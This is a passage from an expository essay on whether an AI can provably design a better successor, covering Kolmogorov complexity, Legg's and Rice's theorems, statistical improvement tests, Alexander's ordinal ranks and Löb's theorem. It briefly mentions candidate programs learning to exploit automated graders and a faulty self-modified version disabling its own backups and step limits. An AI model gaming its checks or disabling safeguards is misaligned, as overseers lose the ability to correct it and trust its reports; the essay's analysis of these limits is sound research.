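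The essay concedes that a mind without any input should not be able to surpass the mathematics of an inconceivably large simulated civilisation. For example, it should not be able to work out the longest time that a 100-state Turing machine can run before it stops. This limits self-improvement without input, but the limit is so far above human ability that it offers no reassurance to anyone who fears an intelligence explosion.

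### Running time and outside information

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program runs. The short description of Pₙ₊₁ that proves the logarithmic limit includes an instruction to repeat the work of all n generations, so someone who has only P₁ must wait for that work to finish before using Pₙ₊₁. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. A copy trained on 10²⁰ games would be good at Go, and a copy trained on one game would not. But if AlphaZero's random numbers come from a fixed formula, the two copies have almost the same complexity, because their descriptions differ only in the number of games.

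An AI can improve in the ways that matter to its users without becoming much more complex. It can draw conclusions implicit in what it already knows, store them, and use them to reach others faster. It can also rewrite its code to run the same methods in less time.

The theorem also requires a closed system, and almost no AI is closed. Once a program reads data, the description of its successor has to include the data, and the limit becomes

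K(successor) ≤ K(designer) + K(data) + c.

A gigabyte of data can add as many as 8 billion bits, while a million rewrites without outside input can add only about 30. Mahoney himself estimated that human brains can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge, although the genes that build them contain only 10⁷ bits. If that is roughly right, people take in about a hundred times as much information as they are born with. McCabe considered the issue moot because any real device has very complex input. Designers who build prototypes and measure the results also take in information from outside.

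The part of the argument that remains is true but modest. A system has to learn by observation any facts about the world that do not follow from what it already knows. If somebody tosses a coin and hides it, for example, an AI that cannot tell how it landed cannot find out by designing a smarter AI. The pace of observation may therefore limit how fast a system improves. People who expect rapid self-improvement can accept this and still disagree about how much the remaining facts matter.

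### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

One kind of ability does require complexity, and a commenter on *Contra Anton* cites this as the sound part of @atroyn's argument. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last mistake.

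A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning is. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns **every** sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor p always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. The program that produces this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so K(p) > n − c. Probabilistic predictions do not help much, because the program can always output the bit to which p assigns the lower probability.

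This lower limit is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless sequences. To make a prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits until the stored number of them have printed enough bits, then uses the output of one that matches the data so far. The stored number serves the same purpose as the count of crossed-off programs in Blum's theorem, and is just as hard to find.

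We can now combine the two theorems. Call the largest n for which a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n its level. After n rewrites, the successor of a closed designer P₁ has a level of at most

K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + a constant.

This result is the best support that Kolmogorov complexity offers for the impossibility claim. It sets a real limit on an important ability, and a closed designer cannot exceed that limit, however clever it is or however long it computes.

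However, the ceiling depends on the designer's complexity, while the impossibility claim is about its ability. A one-gigabyte program can have a complexity of up to 8 billion bits and still be a poor predictor, for instance if most of it is a database of recipes. The theorem allows such a program to design successors far better than itself, though it does not show that the program could find them. To rule out appreciable improvement, one would have to show that the designer's level is already close to its complexity, and there is no reason to expect this of an AI that people have built.

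The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely unusual. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. The result still holds if we replace 2ⁿ with a function that grows much faster. The sequences it fails to learn take so long to compute that no realistic process could generate them, so a short program can, in the limit, learn to predict any computable sequence we will ever meet.

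This is mostly enough to defend the claim in *Contra Anton* that near-ideal reasoning fits in a short program. The ideal in question is Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an elegant theory that no program can carry out exactly. By Legg's theorem, any short program used in its place must fail to predict some fairly simple sequences, but those sequences may not matter.

The short predictor is useless in practice for a different reason. After 100 bits of data, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for a single prediction. A designer who replaced it with a usable predictor would have made an enormous improvement that Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

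Legg's other main result applies to any consistent set of axioms that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For all n above some number m, the axioms do not prove this statement for any p, although it is true of infinitely many programs. If they did for some large n, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, and then print that p. The search program needs only the axioms, the number n and some fixed code, so p would have a complexity of about log n plus a constant. But p must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction once n is large enough. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

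A designer that insists on proving its successor's level therefore cannot go beyond about 1,000. It could adopt more axioms, which would raise m, but it would need some reason to trust them. Without insisting on proof, a designer might still produce a predictor of a higher level, though probably not by luck. For n = 1,000, a random guess at the number stored in Legg's predictor has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰¹ of being right. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to reinforcement learners, which have to predict rewards in order to choose actions that earn them.

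In a mailing-list post that cites Legg, Mahoney asked how complex a system must be before it can start to improve itself. He suggested that the minimum might be the complexity of its hardware or programming language, plus a model of its environment. The first designer would have to meet this requirement, and an open system could meet part of it by observing its environment.

Choosing a measure that counts running time or memory makes the premise that ability requires complexity more realistic, but the premise about successors then fails. Legg points out that his lower limit carries over to such measures, because reversing a prediction adds almost no complexity. A predictor that can handle every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore have at least about that complexity. But a closed program can easily print a successor that uses more time or memory, for example by changing one number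 in its own text. Whether the successor gets those resources depends on the available hardware. Samuel Alexander's measure, which uses ordinals, avoids the problem with successors, but his limit on design needs an assumption about what the designer knows.

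## Checking whether a designer can tell that its successor is better

A designer can produce a better successor without being able to tell that it is better. LaForge's argument, like most arguments from Rice's theorem, is about recognizing a better successor rather than producing one. Whether the argument works depends on exactly what the theorem rules out.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. He proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm correctly determines, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is a property of what programs compute if any two programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, either both have it or both lack it. Printing 1 when given 0 is such a property, but being under a thousand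 characters long is not, because a short program and a long one can compute the same thing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to length, which anyone can check by counting characters.

The proof, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives in its standard form, turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Consider a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, we use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm for one is an algorithm for the other.) Some program G has the property, because the property is non-trivial. Given any program P and input x, we write a new program N that does two things with its own input y:

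1. It runs P on x and discards any output.
2. If P stops, it runs G on y and prints what G prints.

If P stops on x, N behaves exactly like G and has the property. If P never stops on x, N never reaches the second step, so it runs forever on every input and lacks the property. We could therefore use an algorithm that checks programs for the property to determine whether P stops on x, which no algorithm can do for every P and x.

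Rice's theorem applies to improvement as well. If a score depends only on what programs compute, then "scores higher than the current program p" is a property of what a candidate computes. If any program scores higher than p, this property is non-trivial, so no algorithm can correctly sort all candidates into improvements and non-improvements. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about checks is close to a restatement of Rice's.

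For any given check, their proof also constructs a candidate that the check misjudges. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on input 0 and scores 0 otherwise, and p scores 0. The candidate q runs the check on its own code, then prints 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if not. So the check either accepts a program that is no better than p or rejects one that is better.

### From "no method for every program" to "cannot tell"

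LaForge's premise is that an AI "cannot predict ahead of time whether any new-and-improved code that it writes" will work. The word "any" makes this ambiguous. The premise is true if it means that no single method predicts correctly for every possible piece of code. But his argument needs it to mean that the AI cannot predict whether the code it actually writes will work. The theorem doesn't support that, and a program that prints 1 and stops is a simple counterexample.

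Rice's theorem covers algorithms that run a program as well as those that only read it, so it does not support LaForge's further claim that the AI must test its code because reading the code cannot settle what it does. A proof about a program's code can sometimes show what the program does on infinitely many inputs, which test runs alone never can. Reading the code is therefore the more promising way to get the guarantee LaForge has in mind, which covers all inputs.

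Endless loops are a smaller problem than LaForge suggests. A few lines of code can do the job he wanted a second AI for, by counting the steps a new version takes and restoring the old version if the count exceeds a limit.

A designer can also use a weaker check than an algorithm that sorts all candidates. The check can return either "better" or "don't know", as long as "better" is always correct, and the designer discards every candidate that gets "don't know". For example, the designer can demand a proof that the candidate is better and verify the proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a self-rewriting program of this kind, which ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that every such check misses infinitely many real improvements. A designer can tolerate many such misses because it needs only one improvement at a time.

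Moser and colleagues prove a second theorem, which seems to suggest that a designer might fail to find even one improvement. In this theorem, a search program receives the code of a generator that lists candidates, and it must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. No search program that always finishes can do this for every generator. The proof uses a list whose first candidate runs the search program and is bad if the search picks it and good otherwise. All the other candidates are copies of p.

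This theorem goes further than Rice's, but it applies to a designer that has to choose from a list of candidates somebody else wrote. In the example, no program can score higher than one that prints 1 and stops, and a designer that writes its own candidates could write that program immediately. The theorem is more relevant when whatever produces the candidates can learn to exploit the check, as sometimes happens when people train an AI against an automated grader.

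Researchers had a similar dispute about safety. Some argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, because it could run any program and no algorithm can check every program. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers routinely establish facts about the particular programs they write.

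The original argument assumed that a superintelligent system would run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER answered that people could build the system not to do so, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require running arbitrary programs. It also conceded that complex programs may remain hard to predict in practice, which it considers a serious source of risk. CSER's logic seems right to me, and the same reply works against LaForge.

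### Programs that are better by construction

Some programming languages accept only programs that are certain to stop. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives Coq and Idris as examples. The compiler rejects any program that it can't prove will stop. This includes some programs that would stop, which the programmer has to rewrite in a form that the compiler can verify.

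In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to AI. They suppose that a "judge" program can approve or reject any output, given the input that produced it. They call an AI aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every AI whether it is aligned. But combining components that have a proven property, using operations that preserve it, yields an endless list of systems that provably have the property.

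The main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so any finite stack of layers stops. A chatbot that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, but a cap on the number of steps guarantees that it will. Once a system is certain to stop, a filter can make it aligned. The judge checks each output, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge approves. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. The filtered system may be useless if it often falls back on the default, and somebody still has to write the judge.

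We can adapt the filter to guarantee improvement. Suppose the task is to find a factor of a whole number, other than 1 and the number itself. The current program p tries every divisor up to 1,000 and then gives up. Let q be any new program at all, even one that nobody understands. We build a successor r that works as follows:

1. It runs q for at most a million steps.
2. If q has printed a number, r checks by division whether it is a factor, and prints it if so.
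3. Otherwise, r runs p.

Whatever q does, r finds a factor of every number for which p finds one. To show that r is strictly better, we need only one number on which q succeeds and p fails. For example, 1,022,117 is the product of the primes 1,009 and 1,013, so p fails on it. If q prints 1,009 within the limit, we have proved that r is better than p without proving anything about q on other inputs. The designer can then treat r as the new p and repeat the process.

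r can be slower than p, because it may waste up to a million steps before it runs p. The method also needs answers that a program can check, as in factoring, theorem proving and much of programming. It doesn't help with a task such as giving good career advice, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Estimating improvement by testing

When a proof is out of reach, a designer can estimate how much better a candidate is. Suppose that each task gives a score from 0 to 1 and has a time limit. The designer draws n tasks at random, runs both programs on each, and averages the differences in score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that this average exceeds the candidate's true lead by more than

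√(2 ln(1/α) / n)

is at most α. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use tests of this kind in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's design requires.

With α = 0.05 and 10,000 tasks, the margin is 2.45 percentage points, so the designer adopts the candidate only if its lead in the sample is larger than that. A candidate that is no better than the current program has at most a 5% chance of passing, while one that is truly 5 points better has at least a 95% chance. Detecting a true lead of only 1 point with the same reliability takes about 240,000 tasks, by the formula that Wu and colleagues give.

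If every test had a 5% risk of accepting a bad change, the designer would eventually accept one. Wu and colleagues avoid this by making each test stricter than the last. If test number k uses α = 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the risks sum to 0.05 over an endless series of tests. The designer then has at least a 95% chance of never adopting a change that fails to improve the average score. The number of tasks required grows slowly. The first test needs about 10,700 tasks to detect a 5-point lead with 95% reliability, and the thousandth needs about 27,200.

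Careless testing is much worse. Wu and colleagues simulated a system that adjusts a program for computing integrals and adopts any change that looks better on eight sampled tasks. Within 40 rounds, 76.5% of 2,000 runs in one setting had adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

These guarantees don't conflict with Rice's theorem. Moser and colleagues prove that even a check that uses random numbers cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Their result doesn't rule out the statistical test, which measures an average score under a time limit and may miss small improvements.

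The test depends on drawing fresh tasks after the candidate is final. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any check that uses a known, finite list of inputs, there is a series of programs that pass at every stage and fail on everything outside the list. Fresh random tasks can expose such programs, but they don't reliably catch rare failures. A program that fails on one task in a million has about a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tasks in a test.

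A test with a time limit can also hide losses. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of programs, which we can illustrate with 100 tasks. The first program solves all 100, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each successor solves one more task quickly but no longer solves another that its predecessor solved slowly. After 50 generations, the score has risen to 50, but the program can solve only 50 tasks even with unlimited time. Repeating the test occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It counts as a loss only if slow answers are worth something to the user.

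### Speed and budgets

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) questions whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. The theorem covers only what a program computes, but intelligence plausibly also depends on speed. Fox gives the example of a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Any program has slower versions that give the same answers, so a trait that includes a time limit doesn't depend only on what a program computes. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot, in general, settle whether an algorithm can recognise such a trait.

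This is correct, but Fox also notes that a trait the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable, and often we can prove this directly. Let G be a program that solves tasks of every length quickly. Given any program P and input x, we write a new program that, when it receives a task of length n, first runs P on x for n steps. If P is still running, the new program passes the task to G. If P has stopped, it prints nonsense. If the time limit leaves room for the extra steps, the new program solves every task in time exactly when P never stops on x. So no algorithm can recognise all the programs that solve every task in time. A time limit on each task therefore doesn't make the trait decidable if tasks can be arbitrarily long.

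*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a budget that limits computation, memory, samples, time and tool use. An agent must meet nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires its performance on a randomly drawn task to reach a threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ. Other conditions include that practice on some tasks helps with others and that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.

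Majumdar then argues that no algorithm correctly determines, for every agent within the budget, whether that agent is general. If so, no agent has an internal procedure that can do this either, and Majumdar calls self-improvement schemes that rely on such a procedure "ill-posed".

The proof has a gap, because it applies Rice's theorem to agents that keep within a budget, whereas the theorem is about all programs. The program N in Rice's proof runs P for as long as P takes, which may exceed any budget. Suppose there are finitely many tasks, all the probabilities are fractions, and the budget allows each agent a fixed number of steps. An algorithm can then simulate any agent on every task and calculate whether it meets the conditions. Majumdar's stated assumptions can all hold in this case, yet the problem is decidable. The simulation may well need more resources than the agent's own budget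 allows, but that limit doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

Another of Majumdar's theorems poses a more serious problem for testing. If an agent fails on even one task, then moving slightly more than a share δ of the probability to that task makes the agent fail the breadth condition. An agent that is allowed to fail on 5% of tasks can thus stop meeting the condition when a little over 5% of its work shifts to a task it fails. A test result is reliable only to the extent that the tasks in the test match those that come later, and a much more capable successor would probably take on tasks that nobody had thought to include.

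### Whether a property survives self-modification

A designer may also want some property, such as safety, to last through all later versions. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the text of each program into the text of its successor. What the successor computes must depend only on what the original computes. The rule is "disruptive" for a property if it turns at least one program that has the property into one that lacks it, and if the program that runs forever and its successor both lack the property.

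The theorem is that, for any such rule, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have the property or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem, because whether the two match is itself a non-trivial property of what the original program computes.

Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will have the property, even if we know that the program itself has it. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, the property is "stops on every input", and the rule turns each program into one that runs for ever on every input except 0. The successor always lacks the property, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is right about every program that has it. The theorem holds in this example only because we can't always tell whether the original program had the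 property.

For other rules the stronger conclusion is true. Let the property be "prints an even number on input 0", and let each successor do on input y what its predecessor did on input y + 1. A program with the property passes it to its successor only if it also prints an even number on input 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

But the same rule refutes the paper's further claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A program that initially prints 2y on input y prints 2(y + k) after k modifications. On input 0 that is 2k, so the answer is always even. This algebra proves that the program keeps the property for ever, even though its behaviour changes at every step.

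Gumbau Mezquita also criticises *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper on filters. The criticism is that one finite system can be checked in principle, but self-modification could lead to any finite system, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine which statements hold in all finite structures. Again, this rules out a single method that works for every statement, but particular statements can still have proofs. For instance, if each new version changes only the network inside the filter, the proof that the filter works covers all the versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that makes only certain kinds of change, but expects this restriction to reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. None of these theorems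 establishes how large the reduction would be, and the question remains open.

### When uncertainty limits ability

A successor's ability doesn't depend on whether anyone has proved that it is better. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that improvement is undecidable in general and also constructs self-improving programs, and the two results are compatible. A designer can also make steady progress while being unsure of every step. Suppose that nine in ten of the changes it adopts add a point to its score and the tenth subtracts one. After 100 changes it will be about 80 points ahead, even if it never finds out which changes were bad.

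Uncertainty does limit ability when mistakes are permanent. If each generation has a 1% chance of an error that ends the process, the chance of getting through 100 generations is only about 37%. Backups and step limits make many errors reversible, but they don't help if the faulty version has disabled them or if nobody notices the fault. A cautious designer may then have to test for longer or turn down changes that would have helped. LaForge is right that this takes time and resources. How much it slows self-improvement depends on how much time and resources the tests need, and Rice's theorem implies nothing about those amounts.

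Uncertainty also matters for a designer that requires a proof before adopting a successor. Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability, makes it hard for such a designer to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

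## Proving a limit from what a designer knows about its successor

Samuel Alexander has proved the result that comes closest to the impossibility claim. He ranks idealised agents by the mathematics they know. A designer that knows its successor's code, and knows that the successor believes only true things, always ranks higher than the successor. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) concludes that, for this kind of intelligence and under idealised assumptions, an AI cannot create a more intelligent AI without outside help. The proof is short and correct, so its relevance to real designers depends on whether they fit its assumptions.

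### Programs that stand for ordinals

An AI that can write AIs must be more than a program that prints programs, since such a program might print programs that can't write anything. A program that prints program-printing programs has the same problem one step later. Alexander avoids this regress by defining a set of programs all at once, as the smallest set such that a program belongs to it exactly when everything the program prints belongs to it. He calls the members "intuitive ordinal notations", or notations for short.

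The simplest notation is the program "End", which stops immediately without printing anything, so nothing it prints lies outside the set. A program that prints "End" is therefore also a notation, and so is a program that prints that program.

Each notation has a value, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints. "End" has value 0, a program that prints "End" has value 1, a program that prints that program has value 2, and so on. A program that runs forever and prints each of these in turn has value ω, the smallest ordinal greater than every whole number. A program that prints this program has value ω + 1.

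*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* extends the series. A program that starts from ω and prints every later stage (ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on) has value ω·2. Repeating this gives ω·3 and ω·4, and a program that prints all of those has value ω². Each jump takes some insight, because you have to notice the pattern in your steps and write a program that goes through all of it.

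A program that prints its own text is not a notation, because nothing requires the smallest set to include it. If you start from a notation, choose one of the programs it prints, then choose one of the programs that one prints, and so on, you will always reach a program that prints nothing. You may never reach one if you start from a program that prints itself, because you can keep choosing that same program.

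No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its value would then be greater than its own value, which is impossible.

### Why the designer outranks its successor

Alexander's idealised agents know a fact if they would list it when told to spend eternity listing everything they know. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program it knows to be a notation. An agent that recognises only the finite stages has rank ω. If it also recognises the program that prints them all, it has rank ω + 1.

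Suppose that a truthful designer X makes a truthful successor Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X then has a higher rank than Y:

1. X uses Y's code to write a program P, which simulates Y listing notations for ever and prints each one.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that P prints only notations.
3. A program that prints only notations is a notation, so X knows that P is one.
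4. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of everything Y lists, which is exactly Y's rank.
5. X's rank is greater than the value of every notation X knows, including P, so it is greater than Y's rank.

For example, if Y recognises only the finite stages, then P prints all of them and has value ω. X knows that P is a notation, so X's rank is at least ω + 1.

X has to write P and reason about it but never has to run it, so the argument applies even if X lacks the computing power to simulate Y. Similarly, a programmer can combine two functions without executing either.

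The proof works with weaker assumptions than the theorem states. X has to know the rule in step 3 but doesn't need to know anything else about ordinals. Y can be wrong about other subjects, such as history or chemistry, as long as X knows that Y is right about which programs are notations.

The theorem covers self-modification if we treat the rewritten agent as the successor. It also applies when X picks one of several possible successors at random. If X knows that the result will be truthful whichever it picks, X must know that each candidate is truthful, and so it outranks them all.

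### Chains that must end

If each agent in a chain knows the code and truthfulness of the next, the ranks fall at every step. Every strictly falling sequence of ordinals ends, so the chain must end too. The corollary that every such chain ends does not mention rank, and *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* recommends it to readers who don't accept rank as a measure of intelligence.

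The corollary sets no fixed limit on the number of generations. A sequence that starts at ω must next fall to some whole number. That number limits how many steps can follow, but it can be a million or 10¹⁰⁰. The last agent in the chain can still make successors, but it cannot know both the code and the truthfulness of any of them.

Logicians have found a close parallel among mathematical theories. One theory can sometimes prove that another is sound for a large class of statements, including statements that some ordering has no endless descent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) shows that, above a certain basic strength, there is no endless chain of theories that are sound in this way and in which each proves the next one sound. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves a similar result the way Alexander does, by assigning each theory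 an ordinal and showing that the ordinals fall.

Endless chains do exist if each theory has to prove only that the next one is consistent, meaning that the next one never proves a contradiction. Walsh (2021) reports in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that all the known examples are artificial. Alexander notes that such constructions don't work for agents with the richer language his theorem requires. Whether a chain has to end therefore depends on how strong a guarantee each designer wants. The endless chains don't model self-improvement, though, because each theory in them is weaker than the one before.

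### Does making something mean knowing its code?

Alexander calls it a key assumption that an agent that creates another without help must know the other's source code. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* traces the idea to Kurt Gödel, who remarked that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures, because they have only those it gave them. This is false of programs, since someone can write a ten-line program without knowing whether it ever stops. But the theorem requires only that the creator know the code, which is much easier.

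X doesn't have to read Y's code. Suppose X writes a training program that takes no outside input and prints Y. X can then describe Y as "whatever this training program prints" and write a P that runs the training program first. The proof works as before, even if Y's code is a trillion numbers that nobody has looked at.

Outside information is a better way to avoid the assumption, because Y may keep learning after X has finished it. For example, a mathematics professor whom Y trusts could tell it that some program is a notation. Alexander answers that at any moment Y has made only finitely many observations, so we can tell X what they were and then compare the two. This compares their reasoning fairly, but it shows only that X outranks Y once X has Y's observations, not that X outranked Y when designing it.

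X could keep its lead if it knew that Y would stay truthful whatever Y heard. X could then write a program that lists everything Y might conclude from any finite series of observations. But a successor that believes its professor would also believe the professor's mistakes, so X can know that such a successor will stay truthful only if X knows that the professor is reliable.

Alexander himself points out another exception, in which two designers, X and X′, split the work of writing Y and each keeps its part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y without knowing all of its code, so the theorem applies to neither of them and Y may outrank both. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which states that no endless line of organisms can have only one parent in each generation. He suggests that people might create many different kinds of AI if they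 want robust ones, or limit the variety if they fear losing control.

The exception is narrow, because Y can outrank each designer but not their pooled knowledge. An agent that knew everything X and X′ know, along with whatever follows from the two together, would be truthful, have all of Y's code and know that Y is truthful, so by the theorem it would outrank Y. The designers must also keep some of their own code secret from each other, because if each knew the other's code and truthfulness, each would outrank the other, which is impossible. Alexander adds that if a single agent made both designers, and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, that agent would also outrank Y.

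### Does the designer know that its successor is truthful?

This assumption is harder to defend. Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent successor should make one that doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. That seems right, but the theorem requires the designer to know that it has succeeded.

The simplest case is again a designer that copies itself. Alexander replies that if a truthful agent knows its own code, it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no idealised agent of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

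The reply saves the theorem but not the impossibility claim. A truthful agent that copies itself has made a truthful equal and lacks only knowledge about what it made. By the theorem's contrapositive, if a successor's rank is at least equal to its designer's, then the designer doesn't know the successor's code or doesn't know that the successor is truthful. Like Rice's theorem, this result limits what the designer can know.

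"Know" also has a strict meaning here. Suppose that after years of testing, X is 99.9% confident that Y is truthful. X can then be 99.9% confident that P is a notation, but it doesn't know this in Alexander's sense, so P doesn't count towards X's rank. Engineers routinely rely on this kind of confidence, and an X that does so may well build a successor of higher rank, but it also risks building one that believes something false.

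*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* says in one place that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", and in another that the argument seems to disprove an explosion or at least severely limit it. The theorem supports only the first, weaker claim.

### Knowledge without limits on time

Alexander assumes that knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, including theorems whose shortest proofs would fill the universe. The assumption is common in the logic of knowledge, and Alexander defends it as an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics.

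Ignoring time distorts an account of problem-solving more than ignoring friction distorts many problems in mechanics. If a suitably idealised mathematician knows that a theorem-proving program starts from true axioms and uses only valid steps, then by Alexander's theorem the mathematician outranks the program. Yet the program might prove in a minute what would take the mathematician a lifetime, so anyone with a conjecture to settle would rather have the program.

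Alexander accepts that a successor might run so much faster than its designer that the designer could not feasibly simulate it, and that it might be better at solving problems. He compares a line of such successors to a mathematical game in which a hydra grows as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end. The successors may look more impressive for many generations while the range of what they could know in principle shrinks.

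A designer can keep improving its products forever without contradicting the theorem. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* describes a master agent that does this, with every agent it designs ranking below the master itself. A master of rank ω² could make agents of ranks ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. If the master is slow and its products are fast, the practical result could look very much like an intelligence explosion.

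### Does rank measure intelligence?

Alexander argues that rank measures something real, though he does not claim it is the one true measure of intelligence and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He reasons that an agent that knows how to reach some notation can repeat the same technique to reach somewhat larger ones, but needs a new idea to get much further. He compares the ordinals to a ladder that agents climb by using intelligence. The ladder is a good measure because no agent can reach every rung, whereas a clever programmer can write an otherwise stupid program that gets full marks on any given IQ test.

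Writing programs for larger and larger ordinals probably takes creativity, but an agent's rank doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. If a programmer gives a simple agent one powerful, true axiom, that agent may outrank one that worked out everything it knows for itself.

Rank may also miss a great deal of mathematics. Alexander notes that it resembles a standard measure of the strength of theories. Walsh describes the usual version of that measure as somewhat coarse, because adding any true statement of a certain kind to a theory leaves its measured strength unchanged. Every true statement of ordinary arithmetic is of this kind, so adding Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom, along with a thousand other deep facts about whole numbers, would make no difference. If Alexander's rank behaves the same way, a successor could know far more number theory than its designer and have the same rank.

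### Trained networks

The people or programs that train a neural network can read all of its weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), so they know its code. But they don't know that it is truthful, and usually it isn't, since language models make false statements about mathematics and other subjects. So the theorem doesn't apply to a designer that trains such a network, and the network may be better or worse than its designer.

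The measure also fails for agents with false beliefs. A program that is not a notation has no value, so an agent that mistakes one for a notation has no rank. Closure under deduction makes this worse, because an agent that believes one contradiction would believe everything. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* proposes extending the theory to realistic agents with a thought experiment in which we order each agent to state facts of the right kind for ever, and cut off its senses. Some agents might fall silent, make false statements out of spite or never draw an obvious conclusion, and Alexander admits that the theory reveals little about those. Most trained networks would be in this group.

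A filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose could make a network truthful if it passed on only valid proofs in some fixed theory. A designer that knows the theory is sound then knows that the whole system is truthful, so the theorem applies. But no network can raise the system's rank above the highest rank the theory allows, and a blind search through all possible proofs would also reach that rank, given unlimited time. Replacing a poor network with a brilliant one might cut the time for a proof from a billion years to an hour without changing the highest rank the system can reach.

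### Löb's theorem

A designer that uses such a filter has to get its knowledge that the theory is sound from somewhere. It cannot get it from the same theory. Walsh states the classic result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent theory of the usual kind proves its own consistency. (The usual kind includes some basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list.)

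Martin Löb extended this to single statements in 1955. Let T be such a theory and A any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", then T proves A. So T can prove that its own proofs of A are reliable only when it can also prove A.

We can derive this from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The extended theory proves that T does not prove A. If T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to T leads to no contradiction, so the extended theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves A.

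Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, applies this to a machine that may act only on what it has proved. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the theory proves A, but it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

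### Successors that act on their own proofs

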